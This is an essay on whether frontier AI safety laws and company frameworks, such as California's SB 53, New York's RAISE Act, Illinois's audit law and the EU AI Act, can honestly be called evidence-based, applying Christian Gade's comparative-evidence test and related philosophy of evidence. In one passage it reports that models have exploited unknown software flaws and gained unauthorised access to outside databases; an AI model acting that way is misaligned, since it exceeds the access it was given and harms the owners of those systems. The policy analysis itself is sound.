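# Can frontier AI safety standards be called evidence-based when no alternative has been tested?

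## What are frontier AI safety standards, and what does "evidence-based" mean?

Frontier AI safety standards are rules and published commitments about how developers must assess, limit or report the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some are laws that carry fines, while others are policies that companies write for themselves and can change at any time. The oldest date from 2023, and the standards mostly concern a few severe dangers: a model helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or operating outside its developer's control.

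Evidence-based policy is policy chosen because evidence about its effects supports it over an alternative. Governments have used the phrase since the 1990s for policies on schools, hospitals and social programmes. Supporters and opponents of frontier AI rules now use the phrase or a similar one, although the rules are new and nobody has compared most of them with an alternative.

### Where evidence-based policy came from

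The phrase "evidence-based" began in medicine. In the early 1990s, a group of physicians advocated "evidence-based medicine", in which doctors would rely less on habit and seniority and more on systematic studies of which treatments work. They valued most the randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants by chance to receive an intervention or not, so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the intervention.

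Medical bodies then ranked types of study by quality. *Evidence-based policy*, a critical history of the movement by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright with Goldfinch and Howick, reproduces a typical ranking from the Scottish Intercollegiate Guideline Network. The ranking puts randomised trials and reviews of such trials at level 1, observational studies (which compare groups that were not randomly assigned) at level 2, case reports at level 3 and expert opinion at level 4. A clinical recommendation gets the top grade only if it has strong level 1 evidence that applies directly to the patients in question. One handbook of the period advised doctors to stop reading any study that had not randomised its participants.

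Governments then borrowed the idea. Britain's Labour government made evidence a principle of policymaking in its 1999 white paper *Modernising Government*. It designed Sure Start, a programme for poor families with young children, around reviews of which early interventions were likely to work, and later paid for a £16 million study of whether the programme worked. In the United States, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required schools that received certain federal funds to use methods based on scientific research, and the Department of Education set up a clearinghouse in 2002 to tell teachers what works.

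Cartwright thinks the rankings exclude far too many kinds of evidence. Oxford's council could not have found a trial to consult when deciding whether to build a leisure centre on a new housing estate. Economic modelling and deduction from established theory can also establish a result if their assumptions hold, but the rankings include neither. She argues that policymakers lack a usable theory of what counts as evidence, how strongly each piece supports a conclusion and how to weigh the pieces together.

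Cartwright's complaint matters for AI because much of the evidence cited in arguments about frontier AI rules consists of incident reports and expert judgement, which sit on the bottom two levels of the Scottish ranking. Laboratory tests of models aren't on it at all. Anyone who treated the ranking as the definition of "evidence-based" could dismiss nearly every frontier AI standard, and Cartwright gives good reasons not to do that. Her criticism doesn't undermine another point she makes, that the rankings exist to judge claims of efficacy, meaning claims that doing something brings about an effect. A randomised trial supports such a claim by comparing people who got the treatment with people who did not.

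### The main standards in late 2026

Frontier AI safety standards began with company safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which surveys these frameworks and the laws that followed them. In a framework, the company mainly promises to have specified protections in place if a model reaches a stated capability. It tests each model against these capability thresholds, and as results approach one, it tightens security, restricts access or holds the model back. OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and the ability of AI to improve itself. Anthropic applied a stricter tier of protections when it launched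 Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to write frameworks of this kind, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. Without outside enforcement, a framework binds a company only as far as the company wishes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

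State law has since made the practice mandatory for the largest firms. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and follow it. The law covers firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. It lets the developer choose the danger thresholds and the tests. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists other duties, including a yearly review of the framework, a public report with each new frontier model, and a quarterly summary, sent to the state's emergency office, of catastrophic risks from models that the company uses internally. The law also prohibits developers from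 lying about any of these matters.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same text as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Under the amended version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports (New York State Senate, 2026). Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

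Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the new element as a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The engrossed text of the bill, a version printed before final passage, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from tying the fee to the result (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. A good audit will show whether a company kept its promises, but the auditor need not examine whether those promises made anyone safer.

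The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models that it classes as carrying systemic risk, based on the models' size and capability. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, but those that don't sign it must prove compliance another way. Signatories write a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market and sort risks into tiers by measurable capability. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do, and providers must estimate when their models will pass the highest tier. The list of risks is slightly longer than in the American laws because it includes harmful manipulation of human behaviour. Providers must also report serious incidents, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that lawyers disagree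 about what counts as one.

The European duties and SB 53 already apply. The start date for New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is January 1, 2027, according to the state's statute book. Illinois's law takes effect in two steps, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
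|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Under the code: two days for the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if serious harm is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | January 1, 2027 (disclosure statement, whistleblower duties); January 1, 2028 (framework, audit) | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |

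The state laws may not last in this form. In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI firms, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### The argument over SB 1047

The dispute over Senate Bill 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, shows how people use the word "evidence" in this field. The bill would have required developers to test large models extensively before and after launch, build in a way to shut them down, and accept liability for certain harms. California's legislature passed it in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

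In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for acting. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and he thought a California-only approach might well be justified, but he said any such approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He thought the bill lacked an empirical analysis of AI systems and where their capabilities were heading. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, when smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. These objections all concern where the danger lies. Newsom also warned that the bill could give the public a false sense of security and might curtail innovation, but he offered no evidence for these claims about its effects.

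Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, had written to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, seven weeks earlier. In her letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she combined several complaints. She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and ample evidence of everyday harms such as discrimination and misinformation, which the bill largely ignored. She noted that there were no standard tests yet of whether a model could cause the harms the bill named, so she doubted the bill would achieve its goals. She also warned that developers would stop sharing their models openly or would keep them out of California, and pointed out that Meta had recently withheld some models from Europe because of its rules. She concluded that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary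 basis".

The Meta example is a single case involving a different set of rules, but it shows how a company responded to regulation, and the exchange contains little else of that kind. Twelve days later, Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo argued more directly about the bill's effects. They wrote that developers in other states could still release powerful models openly and Californians could download them, so the bill would have "minimal effect" on anyone trying to build a weapon (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They preferred federal controls on the physical tools that weapon-makers need. This is the first argument in the exchange to compare a policy with an alternative, but it relies on the legislators' reasoning about how each would work, without measurements of either.

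Other calls for evidence-based AI policy explicitly require evidence of the danger. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect several of these calls, which they worry can become an excuse for delay. In one, seventeen researchers argue that the "risks should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit themselves heavily, but that sentence sets no such standard for the policy.

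Supporters of regulation have claimed evidence for their side too. In a California State Senate press release after the veto, Wiener rejected any implication that SB 1047 was "not based in empirical evidence", and in the same sentence he pointed to the leading AI experts who had helped craft it. Expert authorship may be a good reason to trust a bill, but it would be level 4 in the Scottish ranking.

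The veto led to a more careful claim. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom had promised a science-based analysis of frontier models with help from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. The result was the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group aimed to examine the best available research on foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models, and to offer "policy principles grounded in this research". It took no position on any particular bill. The group therefore claimed a research basis for its principles, but not for SB 53, the statute that later put its approach into law.

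Some defenders of the newer laws describe them as a way to get evidence. New York's legislature wrote in the RAISE Act's findings that policymakers could protect consumers by "building a robust and transparent evidence environment". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a partial answer to an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks useless or harmful rules and waiting for evidence risks leaving people unprotected. On this view, the law makes companies disclose what they know so that later policies can rest on more evidence. That may be an excellent reason to pass it, but it also suggests that the evidence was not yet available when the legislature voted.

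### Evidence of a hazard and evidence of a policy's effects

Much of the confusion in these exchanges comes from using "evidence" in two senses. It can mean evidence of a hazard, which suggests that something may cause harm, or evidence of a policy's effects, which shows that adopting the policy changes what happens compared with doing nothing or doing something else. Newsom and the seventeen researchers were asking mainly for evidence of the hazard, whereas the medical tradition that the phrase "evidence-based" comes from was concerned with effects.

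Suppose researchers find that a new model lets people with little training break into company networks they could not otherwise breach. A legislator cites the finding in support of a law like New York's, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. For the law to help prevent such a break-in, the developer would have to notice the misuse, and the misuse would have to count as a critical safety incident. Under the New York and Illinois definitions, it probably would not. Those definitions cover a cyberattack mainly when a model conducts it without meaningful human oversight and the attack kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They do not cover a person who directs a model through a break-in and steals customer records.

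Even if the incident were large enough to report, the law would help stop the next attack only if an official read the report, worked out what to do, and had the power to do it in time. The law would also make no difference if the developer would have reported the incident anyway. The researchers' test, however good, provides no evidence about these steps, so proving that a model can help an attacker does not show that a reporting law would stop the attack.

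Evidence about hazards still matters a great deal. A safety law is useless if there is no hazard, and the worse the hazard, the more a small reduction is worth. Hazard evidence can also narrow the choice of rules. If the main danger came from thieves copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, then security requirements would look more promising than limits on what a chatbot may answer. Hazard evidence has grown since Lofgren wrote. Ziosi and her co-authors report that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents give anyone who doubted in 2024 that frontier models posed serious cyber risks good reason to reconsider, but they provide much less evidence about whether SB 1047 would have reduced those risks.

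The same gap is also a problem for opponents of regulation. Limited evidence of a hazard weakens the case that a law is needed, but it does not show that the law would fail or drive developers away.

Evidence of effects is also harder to get here than in medicine, where a hospital can treat half its patients and compare them with the rest. SB 1047 never took effect, so it has no results to compare with those of SB 53. New York and Illinois largely copied California's design, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider consensus forming around published safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models nationwide. This makes compliance easier, but it also makes the laws' effects harder to measure, since few American developers of frontier models remain outside the rules for comparison.

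A standard may be a good idea even if nobody can yet honestly call it evidence-based. People often have to act on hazard evidence and judgement, and sometimes they are right to. But calling a policy evidence-based is a claim about the support it has. The philosopher Christian Gade has proposed that policymakers may make this claim only if there is evidence about how the policy's effects compare with those of an alternative. For most frontier AI safety standards, nobody has tried the alternative. Can a policymaker still call such a standard evidence-based, and if so, what could replace the missing comparison?

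## When is someone justified in calling a policy evidence-based?

Christian Gade, who studies crime and conflict management at Aarhus University in Denmark, published his test in the journal *Evidence & Policy* in 2023. He thought "evidence-based" had become a buzzword that people used without asking what entitled them to it. Gade holds that a policymaker, whether a person or an organisation, is justified in calling a policy evidence-based if three conditions hold, and not otherwise:

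1. The policymaker has comparative evidence, meaning evidence about the policy's effects relative to the effects of at least one alternative.
2. This evidence supports the policy according to at least one preference that the policymaker actually holds in that policy area.
3. The policymaker can give a sound account of the support, explaining both the evidence and the preference.

A preference here is an outcome that the policymaker wants, such as fewer deaths or lower cost. In Gade's running example, a justice minister wants low recidivism, meaning that few offenders commit new crimes, and has evidence that policy A leads to less recidivism than policy B. She may call policy A evidence-based if she can explain that she has this evidence and this aim.

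In *Everybody can claim that a practice or policy is evidence-based*, Gade requires a comparison because he thinks calling policy A evidence-based amounts to claiming that it has better effects than some alternative. Evidence about A alone cannot support that claim. He adds that the alternative can even be a placebo. It can also be the present rules, so a study of reoffending before and after a reform would count, though such studies are often weak. Evidence that crime is a serious problem would not count, and neither would evidence that officials carried out the reform as planned.

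Some people use "evidence-based" more loosely, to mean only that somebody consulted research. Gade's reading fits the term's medical origin better. It also fits how the term is used in political disputes, where politicians who call their own policy evidence-based usually imply that their opponent's is not.

The preference has to be one that someone actually holds, because there is no end to the preferences someone could hold. A policy that increased reoffending, for example, would satisfy someone who wanted more crime. If imaginary preferences like this counted, a policymaker with any comparative evidence could call any policy evidence-based, and the term would be meaningless.

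A policymaker who says that a policy is evidence-based "because I say so" does not meet the requirement of a sound account. A reader of Gade's article for the London School of Economics complained that it lacked clear links to the underlying research, and Gade replied that references should be part of this requirement. He says little else about what makes an account sound.

Someone can meet Gade's three conditions for calling a policy evidence-based even if the evidence played no part in the decision to adopt it. A minister could adopt policy A because her party had promised it, come across the supporting study a year later, and meet all three conditions from then on. Most people who hear that a policy is "based" on evidence would assume that the evidence came first.

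### What a justified claim leaves unsaid

A claim that passes the test would, in full, read something like "Policy A is evidence-based for this policymaker, compared with policy B, with respect to outcome X, given evidence E." Simply calling a policy "evidence-based" leaves out most of these details, so two people can both use the phrase correctly and still disagree about what to do.

In one of Gade's cases, a single policymaker cares about both recidivism and cost, and the evidence favours policy A on recidivism and policy B on cost. She may call A evidence-based in relation to recidivism and B evidence-based in relation to cost, but she can implement only one, so she has to weigh the difference in recidivism against the difference in cost.

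In an invented example, 30 of every 100 offenders reoffend under policy A, which costs €10,000 per offender, and 35 reoffend under policy B, which costs €6,000. For every 100 offenders, A costs €400,000 more than B and prevents five more people from reoffending, or €80,000 for each. A good study can establish that price, but whether it is worth paying depends on how much the minister cares about each outcome.

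Two governments can adopt different policies on the basis of the same study, and both can justifiably call their policies evidence-based. One puts public safety first and adopts A, while the other is short of money and adopts B, and neither has misread the study. In *Revisiting the base in evidence-based policy*, Schneider, Slanickova and colleagues mention a real case that looks similar. The United Kingdom has had six different policies on culling badgers, all based on largely the same evidence. Two governments with identical aims could also adopt different policies because they have different studies or trust different kinds of study.

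What a policy is compared with matters just as much. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the drug patients already take. If an official had evidence that California's SB 53 reduces accidents compared with having no rule, she could call the law evidence-based relative to no rule. A critic with evidence that strict liability reduces accidents even more could call a liability law evidence-based relative to SB 53 without contradicting her.

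Gade is one of the leaders of the Konfliktråd Impact Project, a Danish randomised controlled trial named after the police programme in which victims and offenders meet. The trial randomly assigned 101 cases to mediation and 99 to a restorative justice conference, another form of meeting between the two sides, and surveyed participants one month and six months afterwards. Victims rated mediation significantly more highly than conferences, while offenders' ratings showed no significant difference. A police force that wants satisfied victims could therefore call mediation evidence-based compared with conferences, but a force that cared only about offenders' ratings could not call either one evidence-based compared with the other. The trial does not show whether mediation is better than an ordinary court case, because every case in it was assigned to one of the two kinds of meeting.

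Whether the claim is justified also depends on who makes it. Gade's first condition is that the policymaker *possesses* comparative evidence, so an unread study in another ministry's files doesn't count. A governor might be justified in calling a bill evidence-based while a legislator who voted for it out of party loyalty, without knowing the evidence, would not be. Answering "Is SB 53 evidence-based?" therefore requires knowing who is making the claim and what SB 53 is being compared with.

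### Does the label then mean too little?

Gade accepts any type of comparative evidence and any preference. He rejects a stricter rule that would count only certain kinds of study and certain aims, because people belong to different epistemic and moral communities, with their own standards of evidence and their own values. He thinks these communities will probably never agree on what should count. Instead, he proposes that policymakers disclose their evidence and preferences so that everyone else can judge for themselves. A citizen may then accept that a minister is entitled to call her policy evidence-based but give this no weight, because he distrusts her kind of evidence or does not share her aims.

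The obvious worry is that almost anyone could qualify. A policymaker would seem to pass even if their policy did worse than its rival on nine outcomes they care about, so long as one small, badly run study found that it did better on a tenth. In *Defining Evidence Down*, Lester objects to this kind of generosity in general, arguing that some evidence is more valid than other evidence and that pretending otherwise "will only preserve the status quo". A favourable study of some sort can be found for most existing programmes, so if any study will do, none of them ever has to change. Hawkins and Parkhurst (2016), in *The 'good governance' of evidence in health policy*, share Gade's wish for transparent decisions that the public can contest. But they also ask for appropriate bodies of high-quality evidence, so on their view being open about a poor study does not make up for its flaws.

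Transparency answers part of this. If a minister says that policy A is cheaper than policy B according to one small survey, her listeners know roughly how much weight to give the claim. The test also excludes more than it first appears to, including every claim that rests only on evidence of a hazard. Much of the argument over SB 1047 is of that kind. The test also excludes Senator Wiener's defence that leading experts helped to write the bill, unless those experts could say how its effects would compare with those of an alternative. Since Gade excludes no type of evidence, a reasoned expert judgement about that comparison might count, and much then depends on how anyone could know about an untried alternative.

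But one weakness of this reply is that Gade requires only that the policymaker be *able* to give an account of the evidence and preferences, not that they publish it. The account may be in an appendix or known only to an adviser, and a citizen who sees only the phrase "evidence-based" in a headline can't judge the claim. To provide the transparency Gade wants, policymakers would have to give the account whenever they call a policy evidence-based.

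A policymaker can wait for the results, see that her policy did well only on cost, and announce that cost was what she cared about all along. Researchers who run clinical trials name their main outcome in advance to prevent this. Gade rightly advises policymakers to identify their preferences first, then collect evidence, then decide. His three conditions don't require that order, though, and outsiders can't directly check which preferences somebody holds. Because the conditions require only "at least one alternative" for comparison, a policymaker can also choose a weak one.

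The most questionable part of Gade's argument is treating evidence and preferences alike. In *Against Polarizing Scene Setting*, Gade (2024) describes himself as an "ethical non-realist", someone who thinks no person's preferences are objectively more valid than another's. If he is right, there is a good reason not to exclude preferences, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to evidence. Assigning people to a treatment by chance protects a study from certain errors whether or not a given community trusts randomised trials. Disagreement about evidence doesn't show that all of it is equally good, and Gade doesn't seem to believe it is, since he says in the same slides that we should gather the "highest-quality comparative evidence".

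The best way to reconcile these positions is to treat the test as a minimum. A claim can pass it and still be weak, so anyone who hears the claim should also ask how good the evidence is, what the comparator was and which outcomes the policymaker left out. This deals with most of Lester's complaint, but with a minimum this low, the public learns very little from the phrase "evidence-based" alone, and a policymaker who wants to persuade anyone has to give those details.

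Gade also separates whether a policy is evidence-based from whether a government should adopt it. An autocrat who wanted to frighten his population could justifiably call public floggings evidence-based if he had good comparative evidence that they frighten people more than fines do. In *A Consequentialist, Democratic, and Evidence-Based Approach to Crime Management*, Gade argues that the population's preferences, settled through democratic institutions, ought to guide how a country handles crime. He would therefore oppose the floggings unless the public had voted for what they achieve, and he admits that this commitment to democracy is a personal preference. Someone who finds it absurd to call the autocrat's policy evidence-based may be treating the term as praise, which it is not on Gade's account.

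### Who has to explain the evidence, and where values enter

*Evidence & Policy* published comments on Gade's article by Zachary Neal and S. Joshua Thomas. Neal compared the test with the philosophers Roderick Chisholm, Keith Lehrer and Alvin Goldman's theories of knowledge. Critics had found fault with all of these theories, and Neal suspected that Gade's argument would have faults too, such as its requirement of a sound account. As Gade reports it, Neal thinks practitioners should not have to explain the nuances of the evidence behind what they do, because that is the job of brokers, who pass research on to those who use it.

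Goldman argued that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say why the process is reliable. A head teacher who always follows the advice of an excellent research service might be in that position. She has good reason to think her reading programme works better than the old one, even though she could not answer questions about sample sizes.

Gade agreed with Neal and said he had always read the condition broadly, so that policymakers may rely on brokers to help explain the evidence and on others to help explain their preferences. This seems right for evidence, since hardly any minister could defend the statistics in a trial report unaided. But the condition must then check whether somebody the minister relies on can produce an account that others can examine, rather than whether she understands the evidence herself.

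Gade has in mind a dialogue in which researchers help policymakers work out their preferences by asking them what they want. This could well help an official who has never had to say whether she would accept some loss of victim satisfaction in return for lower reoffending. But an adviser who is good at drawing out preferences could also supply them, and it is not obvious that the official "actually holds" an aim she first heard from a consultant last week.

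Gade had treated values as part of the policymaker's preferences, separate from the evidence. Thomas made the more fundamental point that evidence may itself be value-laden, and Gade replied that he completely agreed.

The researchers in the minister's study of recidivism had to decide whether an offender counts as reoffending when the police arrest him or only when a court convicts him, and whether to follow him for one year or five. A policy that only delays new crimes could look effective after one year but ineffective after five. These decisions reflect views about what matters, and the researchers made them before the minister compared anything. Studies of AI policy would require similar decisions. For example, a study of New York's RAISE Act that counted only the incidents the law defines as critical would leave out most data theft.

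Schwenkenbecher, Mitova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Cannot Separate Evidence From Values in Public Policy* that nobody can decide whether a policy is evidence-based without appealing to values. Values influence which problem a government takes up and where it looks for evidence, and policymakers rarely state these values. Values also affect how much evidence is enough. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that the proof a person should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, most people would want more assurance about a new vaccine than about a new font for road signs.

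Gade can accept all of this without giving up his test, since he already holds that a justified claim depends partly on preferences. But it makes his transparency requirement more demanding. A policymaker who says she wants low recidivism and cites a study has not disclosed the values that went into the study's design. She would also have to explain what the researchers chose to measure and why she thought the result was certain enough to act on. In his 2024 slides, Gade proposes that politicians clarify the aims while researchers and practitioners find out which methods serve them best, which he says "should not be a political task". If Thomas is right, that division is harder to maintain, because some of the political choices are made during the research.

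### Three slogans about good policymaking

Schneider and his co-authors ask what makes evidence-based policymaking better than other kinds. They look for what they call a legitimizer, the feature of a policymaking practice that gives people good reason to accept its policies. They find three candidates in the movement's slogans, and for each one they think the simple version fails and offer a stronger one.

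| Slogan | Simple version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the science | Government enacts the policy because science recommends it | Decision-makers respond sufficiently to scientific findings and to scientists' insights |
| What works | Government enacts the policy because all the available evidence indicates it will be the most effective | The policy names its desired effects, with evidence that it is the most effective way to achieve them |
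| Follow the rules | Officials gather evidence before deciding, not afterwards to defend a decision | Officials obtain and use evidence according to the relevant procedures |

Many governments claimed to "follow the science" during the COVID-19 pandemic. Schneider and colleagues object that the simple version of this slogan hands political decisions to unelected scientists and offers no guidance when they disagree. The simple version of "what works" fails because evidence can't tell a government what its goals should be, and because there is no single correct way to combine different kinds of evidence. The simple version of "follow the rules" assumes that policymaking moves in tidy stages, which it rarely does. They compare the stronger version of "follow the rules" to an election, where the winner may take office if officials ran the vote properly, even if nobody thinks he is the best person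 for the job.

Gade's test is closest to the stronger version of "what works", because both require a stated aim and evidence about effects. But the stronger version requires evidence that the policy achieves its aim more effectively than every serious alternative, while Gade's test requires a comparison with only one that it beats. Hardly any policy could meet the stronger requirement, and a frontier AI safety standard is very unlikely to.

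"Follow the science" is a different standard. A government could meet it by consulting scientists throughout and changing its draft in response, without ever seeing its policy compared with another. California did roughly this before SB 53, when an expert group reviewed the research on frontier models and the legislature then adopted much of the group's approach. If a defender of SB 53 calls it "evidence-based" to mean that the state listened to scientists, the claim may be fair on Schneider's account, but it would fail Gade's test.

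Gade seems to have the stronger position here. Schneider and his co-authors themselves start from the idea that we should rationally prefer a policy that aligns with the evidence to other possible policies. Listening closely to scientists gives a government a reason to prefer its policy to another only if some of what it heard bears on how the two compare. Evidence of a hazard alone would not be enough.

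Schneider have the advantage on another point. They are interested in how a policy came about, and they want a well-reasoned policy to remain justified even if chance events spoil the outcome. Gade's test also allows this, since it depends on the evidence the policymaker had and not on what happened later. But it guards less well against good luck. The minister who kept a party promise and happened to find a supporting study afterwards passes his test, although nothing in the way she reached her decision deserves credit. People who complain of "policy-based evidence" have cases like hers in mind, and she would fail a test based on procedure.

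A policymaker who cannot meet any of these standards might instead call a policy "evidence-informed", a term that the World Health Organization preferred in a 2021 guidebook because research is only one of several influences on policy. Schneider and his co-authors doubt that the switch changes anything of substance, since someone who says that evidence informed a policy must still explain how it did so and why that made the policy better. They disagree among themselves about which term to use, and one worry they record is that almost anything could be called "evidence-informed".

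### Can policy borrow medicine's standards?

La Caze and Colyvan (2017) distinguish two pieces of advice that people conflate under the name of evidence-based policy. The first is that evidence should inform policy and that governments should evaluate the results. They think this is correct but not new, since it amounts to recommending good policy. The second is that policymakers should apply a specific standard of evidence, in practice usually medicine's ranking with randomised trials at the top. Only the second would make evidence-based policy distinctive, and they think policymakers should drop it.

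Their main reason is that trials in medicine rest on much prior knowledge about causes. They describe the development of imatinib, a drug for a form of leukaemia. Researchers first showed that it stopped particular cancer cells from multiplying in the laboratory and eradicated tumours in animals. They then gave 83 patients progressively higher doses, from 25 to 1,000 milligrams a day, to learn how response varied with dose. They did further clinical studies before running a randomised trial with 1,106 patients in 177 hospitals across 16 countries. After 18 months, the disease had not progressed in 92.1% of the patients on imatinib, compared with 73.5% of those on standard treatment. By then doctors knew a lot about why the drug worked and in whom, so they could use it sensibly outside the trial.

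Their contrasting case is class size. The Tennessee STAR study, a large and well-supported trial, randomly assigned pupils in the early grades to classes of 13 to 17 or classes of 22 to 25, and the pupils in smaller classes did better on standardised tests. California cut its class sizes in 1996 because of this result, but an evaluation published in 2002 found no conclusive link between smaller classes and achievement there. Small classes could help pupils in many different ways, and researchers had no equivalent of laboratory experiments or animal models to separate them. So nobody could tell in advance which of Tennessee's conditions California would also need.

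La Caze and Colyvan add that trials suit only some questions. A trial can compare two or three well-understood options, but a government deciding how to import a farm product without importing its diseases has to design a policy from a very wide range of possibilities. People also respond to policies, so a randomised trial of tighter airport security, even if one were possible, would not show how terrorists would adapt after studying the new rules. The same difficulty applies to rules on frontier AI, because someone blocked by one developer's safeguards can try another developer's model.

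La Caze and Colyvan agree with Gade that policy should have no fixed ranking of evidence, but their argument is stronger. Gade's reason is that communities will not agree on a ranking. La Caze and Colyvan argue that medicine's ranking depends on background knowledge that policymakers mostly lack, a problem that would remain even if communities agreed on a ranking.

They conclude that "evidence-based policy" is best understood as an aspiration to decide rationally, with no method of its own. Gade's test suggests that they give up too early. He requires evidence about how the policy's effects compare with those of an alternative, but he leaves open how researchers produce that evidence. Many sensible policies would fail this test, and it doesn't need a ranking of study types.

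The Californian case is still awkward for Gade. In 1996 the state's officials could cite a randomised comparison, presumably wanted better test scores, and could explain both, so they seem to have been justified in calling the policy evidence-based. One could accept that and say that justified claims sometimes turn out wrong. But Gade asks for comparative evidence about the effects of the policymaker's *own* policy, and the officials' evidence was about smaller classes in Tennessee. Whether it also applied to California depended on how alike the two states were, which the trial could not establish.

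## What can a policy be compared with if no alternative has been tried?

California's officials could at least use a comparison from Tennessee, but a legislator voting on a frontier AI standard usually has none, because nobody has measured outcomes under both the standard and an alternative. Whether she can still meet Gade's first condition depends on what counts as comparative evidence, which is easier to settle after specifying exactly what the evidence must be about.

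### A policy's effect is a difference between two outcomes

Call the policy A, the comparator B and the outcome that matters to the policymaker Y. The effect of the policy is

Y(A) − Y(B),

the outcome under the policy less the outcome under the comparator. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that California would have 12 serious AI incidents in 2027 with SB 53 and 15 without it. Compared with no such law, SB 53 has an effect of −3. If there would be only 10 incidents under a strict liability law, then SB 53 has an effect of +2 compared with that law.

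Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out this way of defining effects, which he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person or place at the same time, and Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. In the invented example, Californians could count the 12 incidents that happened under SB 53 but not the 15 that would have happened without it.

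Holland describes two ways round the problem. A scientist can assume that what she is studying stays the same over time, so that an earlier measurement under B can replace the missing one. This is how we know that a switch turns on a light, though we would be less sure if the light had been flickering by itself. Researchers can also use statistics, giving A to some members of a large group and B to the rest, then comparing the averages. Both methods replace the missing outcome with one observed at another time or in other people, and rely on assumptions that researchers usually cannot test.

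Neither method suits frontier AI very well. Comparing California before and after SB 53 means assuming that 2025 shows what 2027 would have been like without the law, although the models changed enormously in between. Comparing California with Texas doesn't work well either, because developers release the same models in both states.

### Which of the two outcomes is missing

Often a new standard is compared with the present rules, as with Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028. Frontier developers have worked for years without compulsory audits, so officials have some experience of Y(B), the outcome under the present rules, but none of Y(A), the outcome under the new standard.

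Once a standard is in force, people can observe what happens under it but can only infer what would have happened under an alternative. California has SB 53, for example, and not SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. More data on SB 53 won't show what would have happened under SB 1047. Even if California went ten years without a serious incident, a critic could argue that SB 1047 would have prevented incidents too, or that there would have been none whichever law was in force.

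When neither policy has been tried, legislators have to infer the outcomes of both. Members of Congress might face this problem if they had to choose between a law that lets the government block unsafe models and one that makes developers buy insurance against catastrophes. They need only the difference between the outcomes, which can be easier to estimate than either outcome alone. For example, two bills might be identical except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours under one and within 15 days under the other. A legislator can compare them without knowing how many incidents there would be under each, as long as she knows whether officials could do anything useful with the extra twelve days. People who have handled emergencies may be able to tell her.

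### Is "no rule" a known quantity?

Since Gade accepts a placebo as the alternative, he would presumably accept doing nothing as one too. This seems right, because legislators choose between passing a bill and not passing it.

But doing nothing differs from a placebo, because researchers give a placebo to real patients and record what happens to them. Nobody has recorded what happens when a model due in 2028 is released without a rule, because the model doesn't exist yet. People have only observed how earlier, weaker models behaved under the rules of their time. An opponent who says the world has managed well enough without a law is predicting that this will continue with more capable models. He may be right, but having no rule is as untested for those models as having one. To call inaction evidence-based, he would need comparative evidence, just as a supporter of the law does.

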